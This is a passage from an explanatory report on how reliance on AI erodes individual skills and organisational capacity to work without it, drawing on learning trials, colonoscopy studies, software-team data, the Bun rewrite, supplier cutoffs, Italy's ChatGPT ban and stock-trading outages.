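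With ε at 0.01, Park and colleagues put the time needed for recovery at around 1/(αε), or 100/α, which they consider too long for any institution to plan for. That figure takes the very slow pace at the start and extends it, though in their own equation learning speeds up as skill returns. If the person stops delegating altogether, so that *D* is zero, the solution starting from no skill is

(S + ε)/(1 − S) = ε e^(α(1 + ε)t)

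Half the skill returns by the time *t* reaches about 4.6/α, which is less than a twentieth of 100/α. Skill stays near zero in this model mainly because the person keeps delegating everything and so never practises.

The same is true of Omar. If he lost access to the AI at time 10, when his skill was down to 0.12, his skill would return to 0.5 in about 3 units of time, after taking 10 to decline. Whether that is soon enough depends on the work, and a sudden loss of access would give him no time to prepare. He would also need somebody or something to learn from, which may be harder to find if employers have hired fewer juniors and so trained fewer people.

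In simulations by Park and colleagues, people also keep most of their skill while the AI's capability is below a threshold of 0.8, but skill collapses to 0.16 when capability reaches 0.9. They call this the enrichment paradox, after an effect in ecology where a richer food supply destabilises a population. The sudden drop appears at around 0.85 when they simulate many people with random differences between them, and assume that AI can do 70 per cent of tasks and that people copy each other. Without these additions, their two equations produce no sudden drop until the AI is as good as a perfect human. Measuring capability by exam scores relative to experts, they find that GPT-4 had passed the threshold by March 2023. But doing well in a bar exam is much narrower than doing a lawyer's work, so this estimate deserves little weight. There is also little evidence for the forgetting rates. Park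 and colleagues chose each rate to reproduce a single observed decline, and acknowledge that a fit of this kind can't test the model.

### Trials of skill that people never acquired

The best experiments test people who are learning something new, so they measure failure to gain a skill. This is different from Omar's loss of a skill he already had.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and some without AI. Then they all took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study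 assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17 per cent worse on the test. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127 per cent more practice problems but did no better or worse on the test than those without AI.

The hints removed the harm but produced no extra learning, even though students did far better in practice. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have misjudged which of the three groups learned most.

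Adults at work show a similar effect. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, and gave them up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks. The tasks used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once, which the participants had not used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

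According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent. The 17-point gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.010), which is large for an experiment on learning. The AI group scored a quarter lower than the others, a larger relative loss than the 17 per cent in the school trial. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group did not finish faster by a statistically significant margin, partly because some participants spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant.

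How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Those who let the AI write the code, gradually came to rely on it, or had it fix their errors averaged between 24 and 39 per cent. Those who asked about concepts, or had the AI explain the code it wrote, averaged between 65 and 86 per cent. But participants chose their own way of working, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been better learners already. The groups were also small, with only 26 people across the six patterns.

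An earlier experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no harm. Beginners with a code generator made more progress and fewer errors than those without one. When they lost it, they did as well as the others, and a week later they did slightly better, though that difference could have been chance. During training they had also modified code by hand after each piece they wrote with AI, so they were practising throughout and, on either model, should have kept learning.

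*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open website for programming practice and contests that has no enforced ban on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite competitions. Among recent entrants who reached one of these competitions, a shift towards AI-like practice was associated with better results in contests that forbid AI. People who use AI to extend their practice may be the ones who qualify. However, the study is observational, and strong programmers may differ from the rest in many other ways.

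Large datasets rarely settle the matter because they usually record what people did with AI, not what they learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that the experiments that do measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. They also tend to be short. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial took their quiz right after the tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using Trio at work.

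### Whether experts lose skill they already had

The evidence on experts comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that may become cancer.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

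Budzyń and colleagues did not assign examinations at random, so differences in the patients or the season may account for some of the drop in detection. They concluded that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it, which was not significantly different from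 the starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients.

The two studies conflict less than they seem. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall to about 23 per cent, which would be almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. Those doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors had over a year of further practice between the first and last phases, and any improvement from that practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

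Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were using AI for some patients and not for others in the same months, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it by the time their final phase began. The effect may therefore be temporary. It may also be more a change of attention than a loss of skill. Doctors' eyes move less around the screen when AI marks growths for them, and that habit could carry over to examinations without it. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a lapse of attention should be much quicker to correct than a lost skill. The evidence so far clearly shows that AI can stop people from learning something, but a lasting loss of skill in experts is plausible and poorly tested.

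### What users notice about their own skills

In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Seventy-four, about a quarter, agreed that they were dependent on AI. A programmer in this group had noticed their coding skills "begin to atrophy" as they reviewed code instead of writing it. Another participant felt almost helpless without a chatbot, despite knowing that they could learn new things without one.

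These are perceptions, and nobody tested the participants' skills. Those who called themselves dependent used chatbots several times a day, while the rest used them several times a week. Yet when asked whether they would be unable to bear losing access, the dependent group typically disagreed as strongly as the scale allowed. The dependence they describe is mostly a habit of turning to AI first, and it doesn't necessarily mean they would fail without it.

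Lost confidence could still start the loop. People who underrate their own work will delegate more than the results justify, get less practice, and may eventually become as unskilled as they thought they were. But people also overrate themselves. In the Turkish trial, students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. People's own sense of their skill is therefore an unreliable guide to whether they are losing it.

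### Which skills are worth keeping

Some loss of skill does no harm. Few people regret that they can no longer do long division quickly. Shen and Tamkin expect programmers to have less need to remember syntax, the exact form a programming language requires for its commands. They left code writing out of their quiz because programmers can easily fix syntax errors with a web search.

That reply works less well when people need the skill to check the AI. In the earlier example of the hour-long report, the AI costs the equivalent of one minute and checking takes 14. When the checker missed one failure in ten, and each missed failure lost ten hours, the AI had to succeed about 61 per cent of the time to be worth using. If the checker's skill declines and they miss half, it has to succeed 86 per cent of the time. If the same person now also needs two hours to write a report unaided, the required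 rate drops to 71 per cent, because the alternative to AI has become worse too. The decline in writing skill therefore partly conceals the effect of the decline in checking. The office may not notice that effect either, because nobody sees the failures the checker misses.

Another reply is that people can use the time AI saves them to learn something more useful. This is reasonable and has happened with many earlier tools, but none of these trials measured it, and the programmers learning Trio saved no significant amount of time. In a survey and interviews of software developers, *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) found that most used AI to learn new technologies, and one developer said AI made them more willing to try unfamiliar tools. Many also reported that understanding a new technology was harder with AI, and some were uneasy about applying their new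 knowledge without it. These developers may be gaining a wider range of skills that they can use only with AI.

Employers and regulators can also require practice, as with manual flying for airline pilots. Park and colleagues estimate from their simulations that doing 20 per cent of tasks without AI would leave people with 92 per cent more skill than they would otherwise have. The benefit depends heavily on how fast the skill fades (λ). In Huang and Vishnoi's formula for fixed delegation, a person who does a fifth of the work settles at a skill of 0.11 if λ is 2 and 0.71 if λ is 0.1. A period of unaided work at the start of a career should protect more skill than the same amount later, because beginners are closest to the boundary.

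The practice also has to exercise the right skill. Park and colleagues cite research in which airline pilots kept the hand movements of flying, but 38 per cent failed basic tests of whether they knew what was happening to the aircraft. A pilot can fly by hand for a few minutes without having to navigate or diagnose a fault. For a programmer, the equivalent of diagnosing a fault would be finding a bug without help, the task on which the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's trial did worst.

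Practicing without AI lowers output, though the loss can be modest. If the invented office spent a fifth of its time working without AI, at 100 units a week, and the rest working with it, at 130, it would produce 124 units a week. That is 6 fewer than if it always used AI, but its staff would stay able to work without it. An employee who is paid or promoted for output has little reason to accept that loss alone, especially if colleagues don't.

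## How organisations lose the means to work without AI

An organisation can lose the ability to work without AI even if all its employees keep their skills. It may no longer have enough employees to do the work by hand, or it may run on software that none of them has read.

Software is the best-documented case because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record every change they make. A hypothetical team of ten programmers maintains a telephone company's billing software. Before AI, each completes about 20 changes a month, so the team completes about 200.

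### From a trial to redesigned work

At first, two programmers on a team try an AI coding tool on small jobs. If the tool disappeared, they would write the code themselves again, and the team would not have to reorganise. A few months later, everyone on the team uses AI to write most of the code. The programmers describe what they want and check the results, and a second AI system looks for faults in each change. To work without AI again, the team would have to decide who writes what and find time for people to read one another's code.

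*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that 42 of 57 practitioners said AI assistants had transformed how they develop software. But they mostly described faster delivery and less repetitive work, benefits that a team could give up without reorganising.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) had much better data, from a company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging it adds those changes to the main code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

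The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored. Pull requests also became larger, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. However, the number of pull requests doesn't measure how much useful software the developers produced.

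It is less certain how much of the rise in output AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it. The researchers compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12 per cent when someone started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent at the April 2026 level of use. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave estimates of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

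The company also changed how it checked code. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. On these figures, the number of pull requests with no human reviewer rose about ninefold. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent.

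This caused no obvious drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, although He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects. If the company lost AI, it would produce fewer changes, so its reviewers could probably keep up again. Understanding the existing code would be harder. The codebase grew from about 4 to 6.5 million lines over the period, and somebody would have to work out what the unread parts did.

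Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, but the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very prolific people may account for it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review.

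### Higher targets and unfilled posts

The billing team now completes 400 changes a month, and other people plan around that pace. The telephone company starts launching a new tariff every month instead of every quarter, which takes 350 changes a month. Before this, the team could have decided on its own to return to its old pace. Now the sales department would also have to withdraw offers it has already made to customers.

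Then two of the ten programmers leave, and their manager doesn't replace them. AI makes this tempting because it costs much less than a salary. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code, a coding tool from Anthropic, rose twentyfold in nine months but was still only $856 per developer in April 2026. The eight remaining programmers on the billing team can complete 400 changes with AI, but would complete only 160 at their old pace without it. To get back to 200 without AI, the company would have to hire two people and teach them the billing system.

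Some employers have made such decisions policy. He and colleagues cite the online shopping company Shopify, whose chief executive told staff to show that AI could not do a job before asking for more people. They also cite the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Those engineers probably had more recent practice than most at working without AI.

People who leave also take unwritten knowledge with them. An experienced manager, writing on the blog Rands in Repose, blames this partly on layoffs that employers made because they expected AI to raise productivity, and is "certain" that people who simply knew how things worked were among those who left. This is opinion, and nobody appears to have counted such losses.

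The experts who stay may have less time for their own work. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied software projects before and after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Total productivity rose, mostly because less experienced contributors produced more. The core developers reviewed 6.5 per cent more code and wrote 19 per cent less of their own. Such projects produce more but rely more heavily on the few people who understand them.

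### What fewer juniors would mean later

If a firm stops hiring juniors, it may not notice the effect for years. Suppose it has 40 experienced programmers, loses four of them a year, and hires four juniors a year who each take five years to become experienced. If it stops hiring juniors, it will still have 40 experienced programmers five years later, because the juniors already in training will replace those who leave. After that, the number will fall by four a year. If the firm notices in year eight, when it is down to 28, and immediately starts hiring juniors again, the number will still fall to 8 before the new recruits are experienced.

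A single firm could avoid this by hiring experienced people from elsewhere, but that stops working if its competitors have cut back too. AI might shorten the training or reduce the number of experts a firm needs. Neither would help much if the firm lost AI, because someone who trained with AI may never have had to find a fault alone. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), one developer recalled learning to analyse problems before having an AI assistant, which today's juniors don't get to do.

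It isn't clear whether such a decline has begun. Economists at Stanford University have found that young workers' employment has fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to AI. But people can do most of those jobs from home, so remote work could be the cause instead, if employers find beginners harder to train at a distance. Either cause would lead to the same shortage of experts later, but bringing juniors back to the office would help only if remote work were the problem.

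### Code that nobody on the team wrote

By now AI has written much of the billing software, along with the notes that explain it. Programmers call the resulting problem cognitive debt, which *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines as the gap between what a person or team understands about its software and what it needs to understand to do its work. The problem is older than AI, since programmers have always copied code they only half understood. Team members don't all need to understand every part of the software, as long as someone understands each one. The debt becomes serious when there is a part no one understands, and it can go unnoticed while the software works and passes its tests.

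In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured how using a chatbot to write code affects individuals' understanding of it. Each of their 35 participants wrote one small program by hand, produced another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third. They then looked for errors that the experimenters had planted in all three. Participants worked 20 per cent faster on code they had written than on code they had generated, and found 11 per cent more of the errors. Those who had relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

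The gap is smaller than one might expect, but the experiment was unlikely to produce a large one. Each program was a single short function, and participants returned to it in the same session. The chatbot also ran on a fairly small model and could not solve one of the tasks on its first attempt, so people had to engage with what it wrote. People can use agents with less engagement. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and others in which 54 students built a website, some with an agent and some with a chatbot. The agent users scored substantially lower on questions about their own code.

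People who use AI also feel less ownership of the result. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT regarded 45 per cent of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 81 per cent among students who could use Google but not AI. Developers in *Beyond the Commit* felt they could fix a fault in live software faster if they knew the code deeply. If everyone on a team regards the code as somebody else's, the team may have trouble finding anyone who knows it well enough to fix a fault quickly.

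Some evidence points the other way. In a controlled experiment by Borg and others, cited by He and colleagues, programmers who took over code written with AI found it no harder to maintain than code written without it. Careful use of AI can therefore produce code that other people can work on. The experiment is weaker evidence about a team that has accepted AI's code for two years without reading it.

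Such a team can easily turn back to AI for help. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) found that some teams knowingly put off understanding their code as long as it worked. One practitioner explained that when a bug appeared and people could not follow the code, "we let AI inspect it". The study rates this remedy 53.9 per cent effective. Even when the remedy works, the team is no closer to understanding its code and now needs AI for repairs as well as new features.

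### Who could maintain Bun without AI

Bun is a free program that runs software written in JavaScript, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. The translation took 11 days in May 2026 and cost about $165,000 in computing at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

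Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Two other copies, told to look for reasons it would fail, reviewed every line. Sumner read the plan, monitored the output and corrected the process when it went wrong, but no person could have read the million new lines in that time. He relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. He merged the new version once it passed them all. By July, Willison (2026), a software developer, had found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, so the new Bun was apparently already running on millions of devices.

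Sumner did plan for people to maintain the result, so he had Claude translate the code as literally as possible. Engineers who knew the Zig version would find everything in a familiar place, which makes Bun much easier to maintain than a program of the same size that AI had designed from scratch. But familiarity can also mislead engineers, because some code looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Most of the 19 known faults that the translation introduced, since fixed, came from such code. For example, one line that both carried out a task and checked the result always ran in Zig, but Rust left it out of the version that users receive.

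Bun's engineers could therefore probably maintain it without AI, but slowly at first. The Rust version has about 780,000 lines. At a guessed 200 lines an hour, one person would need 3,900 hours to read and understand it all, or about two years of full-time work. The engineers could at first go back to the last Zig version, which still exists, but that becomes less practical with every feature and security fix that exists only in Rust. Nobody has reported trying to maintain the Rust version without AI. For some of Bun's upkeep, an automatic tester now finds faults, Claude writes the repairs, and people review them.

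Few programs have tests as thorough as Bun's or an original author still in charge. Anthropic reports that within a month its developers moved ten code packages, each tens to hundreds of thousands of lines long, to new languages in this way. If the practice spreads to programs whose authors left long ago, there may be no one left who understood the code even before it was translated.

### A fallback that nobody tests

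The billing team does have a written plan for working without AI. All ten programmers could have followed it when the team wrote it, because they had worked without AI a few months earlier. The plan now names a colleague who has left, and it allows an hour for a repair that would begin with reading unfamiliar code. These problems have gone unnoticed because nobody has tried the plan. A rehearsal would take several days, and the team has no time for one alongside its work on the monthly tariffs.

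Suppose the team loses AI for a month. Eight people at the old pace would complete 160 changes. If unfamiliar code makes each change take a quarter longer, they will complete only 128. The withdrawal loss is

400 − 128 = (400 − 200) + (200 − 128) = 200 + 72

Of the shortfall of 72 changes a month, 40 are due to unfilled posts and 32 to unfamiliar code. The company could fill the posts in a few months, but the rest of the shortfall would last until staff learned the code. The tariffs need 350 changes a month, which leaves the telephone company 222 short. Most of that gap comes from its new commitments, since even the original team could have completed only 200.

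To prevent this, programmers recommend keeping changes small enough for a person to review, recording the reasons for design decisions, and checking that somebody understands a change before accepting it. Tavantzis and colleagues found these recommendations in a review of 76 blog posts, articles and discussions. They are sensible, but they come from practitioners' experience and not from trials. They also slow the team down, so a manager who has just doubled the target has a reason to skip them.

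### Losing one supplier and losing AI altogether

So far the team has lost all AI at once. Losing one company's AI is much more likely and usually much less serious. The best-known recent case involves Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, bought it in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to withdraw its models from Cursor on 12 November, because it did not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service. That gave users about eleven weeks' notice, the longest the contract provided for.

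The cutoff never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, which had by then been renamed Grok Build. The case shows which substitutes users had, but not how much a cutoff would have disrupted their work.

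Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) listed three alternatives for users. They could connect their own OpenAI account, though not for every feature, install OpenAI's own coding tool inside Cursor, or switch to another company's model. A co-founder of Anthropic said the company would keep adding computing capacity for its models in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). Cursor's co-founder said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of user traffic, according to The Indian Express's *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He had reason to play down the loss, but users had so many alternatives, all of which also used AI, that most would probably have been working normally within days.

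The company with the doubled target had already made a similar change. It stopped using Cursor in February 2026, and its output kept rising. Its developers had been using Claude Code alongside Cursor since the previous July, which gave them seven months to switch, and they chose the date themselves. A sudden cutoff would have been harder, but this shows that a firm can rely heavily on AI without being tied to one AI product.

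Governments could also cut off a model, for example by restricting exports. If one cut off Claude Fable 5, an early version of which Sumner used to translate Bun, users could still fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's developers also used for their translations. But a broader rule could cover rival models of similar ability too, and then changing supplier would not help. Some customers are slower to switch. The US Defense Department, which had its own dispute with Anthropic in 2026, cannot use a new model for classified work until the model has passed security checks.

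Open-weight models give the strongest protection against losing a supplier. Their makers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and the maker cannot switch that copy off. They tend to be somewhat less capable than the best commercial models. Suppose the best of them is four months behind. If time horizons double every seven months, its horizon is about a third shorter than the leader's. For most of the billing team's changes that would hardly matter, and the team could be back near 400 a month soon after installing it. (Whether rivals and rented computers would have room for everyone if a large supplier failed is another matter.)

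But an open-weight model would not restore the team's own knowledge of the billing system or replace the two people who left. It could also make the team more dependent on AI, because a manager who knows that no supplier can cut the team off has less reason to pay for rehearsals without AI, or to keep a third programmer who can read the code unaided.

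## What outages, bans and experiments show about present dependence

The billing team never rehearsed working without AI, so it would learn how much it depends on AI only by losing it. Real users have lost AI without warning when a service failed or a government blocked it, and researchers have measured what happened next. A few have also taken AI away from volunteers.

### What a sudden loss can measure

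When surveys ask people how well they would manage without AI, the answers are guesses, since most respondents haven't tried it lately. Comparing AI users with non-users can also mislead, because early adopters may be more skilled or motivated, which could explain any difference in output. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Code*, a study of programmers, that a sudden loss of access gives clearer evidence because it affects everyone at once, whatever their reasons for using AI.

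Output might have changed that week anyway, so researchers also look at a similar group that kept its access. For a ban in Italy, with France as the comparison, they would calculate

effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (France after − France before)

Suppose Italian programmers go from 100 code changes a day to 97 after the ban, while French programmers go from 100 to 102. The estimated effect of the ban is −3 − 2 = −5 changes a day. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if output in the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

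The method measures a withdrawal loss but can't divide it into lost benefit and shortfall. In the invented office, where output fell from 130 units a week to 85, it would measure a loss of 45. To learn that 15 of those units were a shortfall, a researcher would also need to know what the office produced before it had AI, or what a similar office without AI produces now.

Postponed work can make the loss look too large. In a one-day outage, that office's output would fall from 26 units to 17. If the staff made up six of the missing nine units later in the week, the outage would have reduced the week's output by only three, but anyone who measured only that day would report a loss of nine. Switching to another tool, by contrast, makes an outage look harmless when losing all AI at once might not be.

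A short outage is also a poor guide to a long one. When a service fails for two hours, people may do something else until it returns, even if they could work without it. In a month-long outage, waiting would rarely be practical. People would relearn old methods and employers could hire, but unfinished work would also pile up and customers might leave, so the daily loss could shrink or grow.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

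Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks from 1 April 2023, citing privacy concerns. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so the ban is evidence about a very early stage of use. Programmers in Italy could still use other AI tools during the ban, including GitHub Copilot.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked over 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered.

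"Output" here means only the chance that a user published a release, a packaged version of a program for others to download, on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, about 24 in 1,000 did so on an average day, and the ban lowered that by about 12 in 1,000. These users' total activity and the amount of code they submitted did not fall significantly. Users who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure.

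Even the fall in releases is uncertain. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 fewer releases per 1,000 users, a fall of between a tenth and nine-tenths. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures on two groups of users for those days, and only one of the eight results was significant. If the tests were unrelated, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a third of the time. The two days also fell in the week before Easter, when offices in Italy may wind down at a different time from those in Austria and France.

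Many Italians seem to have got round the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose significantly, as did use of Tor, software for anonymous browsing. Kreitmeir and Raschky think programmers probably lost time setting up these tools, which would explain why releases recovered within days.

In 2024, the same two economists studied the ban again, comparing the four days before it with the four days after. According to Bonabi and colleagues, the economists found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian users' work, although users closed fewer issues (reports of faults or requests for changes). Less experienced users did more and better work without ChatGPT.

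In a much larger and longer study, Bonabi and colleagues compared GitHub users in Italy with those in France and Portugal. The study covered 88,022 people, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended.

| Study | Period | What it measured | Result for Italian users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | First two business days of the ban, and the next three | Whether a user published a release | About 50% less likely for two days, among users with an organisation; no significant change after that |
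| Their follow-up, 2024 | Four days before and four days after the ban began | Quantity and quality of work | No significant overall change; gains for less experienced users |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | Eight weeks before, four weeks of ban, four weeks after | New projects, code changes and pull requests | Down 6.4% |
| | | Use of new programming languages | Down 8.4% |
| | | Reviews, discussions and reported issues | Up 9.6% once access returned |

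These results conflict less than they seem. A study that covers a few days could easily miss a fall of 6.4 per cent, and releases are so rare that they can halve for two days without much effect on the total amount of work. The best-supported conclusion is that the ban modestly reduced Italian programmers' output over several weeks, rather than halving it.

The studies disagree about beginners, so neither result is reliable on its own. In the 2024 analysis, less experienced users gained from losing ChatGPT, whereas Bonabi and colleagues found that having it raised productivity mainly for novices. Both could be right if beginners who lost ChatGPT at first saved the time they had been wasting on its bad suggestions, but later missed its help. The two teams may also have defined experience differently.

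An average over all programmers also understates the effect on those who really lost access, because many had never used ChatGPT and others kept using it in spite of the ban. If a share *s* of programmers used it, and a share *v* of these users evaded the ban, the average fall *e* is

e = s(1 − v)d

where *d* is the fall among users who did lose access. Suppose a third of programmers used ChatGPT and half of them evaded the ban. An average fall of 6.4 per cent then means a fall of about 38 per cent for each user who lost access. If 80 per cent used it and nobody evaded the ban, the figure is only 8 per cent. Bonabi and colleagues report checks suggesting that evasion and switching made little difference to their estimates, but the answer still depends heavily on how many programmers used ChatGPT in early 2023, for which there were no reliable figures.

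Bonabi and colleagues treat the 6.4 per cent as the amount ChatGPT had been adding to productivity. That is correct only if programmers' output fell to its pre-ChatGPT level and no lower. This is plausible for people who had worked without ChatGPT until a few months earlier, but it would be a much riskier assumption for a team that has worked with AI for three years.

### Stock trading during ChatGPT outages

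Stock exchanges record trades to a fraction of a second, so researchers can look for the effects of outages too short to show up in most other data.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, compared trading on American exchanges during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an account from their university, they found eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023. These lasted from 18 minutes to four hours, with an average of about two hours. Trading volume fell by roughly 10 per cent during the outages. The researchers checked news reports to make sure no other service had failed at the same times.

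Trading volume began to fall only about half an hour into an outage. The delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to prepare their decisions rather than to place orders, since losing a tool for placing orders would have reduced trading at once. Volume fell further for companies that had released news shortly before or during the outage, when investors had something new to read and interpret.

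Cheng and colleagues also found signs of a drop in informed trading, which is trading by people who know or have worked out something that the price doesn't yet reflect. When such people buy, the price tends to rise because other traders suspect they have a good reason. During the outages, trades moved prices less and prices varied less, as one would expect if some informed investors had stopped trading.

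Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) examined 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 and looked only at retail investors, who trade for themselves. It compared each five-minute interval of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days, for the same company's shares, to remove differences between companies and the usual rise and fall of trading over the day. Retail trading volume fell by 5.6 per cent and the number of retail trades by 6.3 per cent. The confidence interval for volume runs from about 1 to 10 per cent, so the effect could be quite small. Some investors may also have switched to another chatbot, in which case the estimates understate the effect of losing access to AI in general.

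The two studies disagree about whether the trades lost during outages were helping the market. Cheng and colleagues conclude that trading with ChatGPT's help makes prices more informative in the long run. Xiaoxue He finds that ChatGPT leads retail investors to similar views and trades. She also finds that when they sell together, they tend to overreact, and prices later recover. During outages, prices were 9 per cent less volatile, and the cost of trading, measured by the gap between a trade's price and the midpoint of the quoted prices, fell by 4.4 per cent. Both accounts could be true, since Cheng and colleagues found that trading fell more among institutions, which may use ChatGPT better than retail investors do.

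The disagreement matters because people depend on a tool only if losing it harms them. If people trade less because they have lost a tool that made them overreact, they and the market may be better off for those two hours. An investor who buys at three o'clock instead of one may lose almost nothing. The fall in volume shows that investors used ChatGPT for something that affected their decisions, but not that they needed it.

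Chong reports that Lin compared ChatGPT outages with power cuts. Earlier research had found that when a power cut affected 0.5 per cent of American electricity customers, stock turnover fell by 3 to 7 per cent on the first full day. The ChatGPT figure is larger, at 10 per cent, but a ChatGPT outage affected all of ChatGPT's users rather than a small share of customers, so power evidently mattered far more to those who lost it.

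These outages are all old by AI standards. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT now has more than twelve times as many weekly users as in November 2023, so a similar failure would affect far more investors. They would also have better rival products to turn to, but those could fail at the same time, as several AI services did on 3 September 2026.

### Whether people do worse than if they had never had AI

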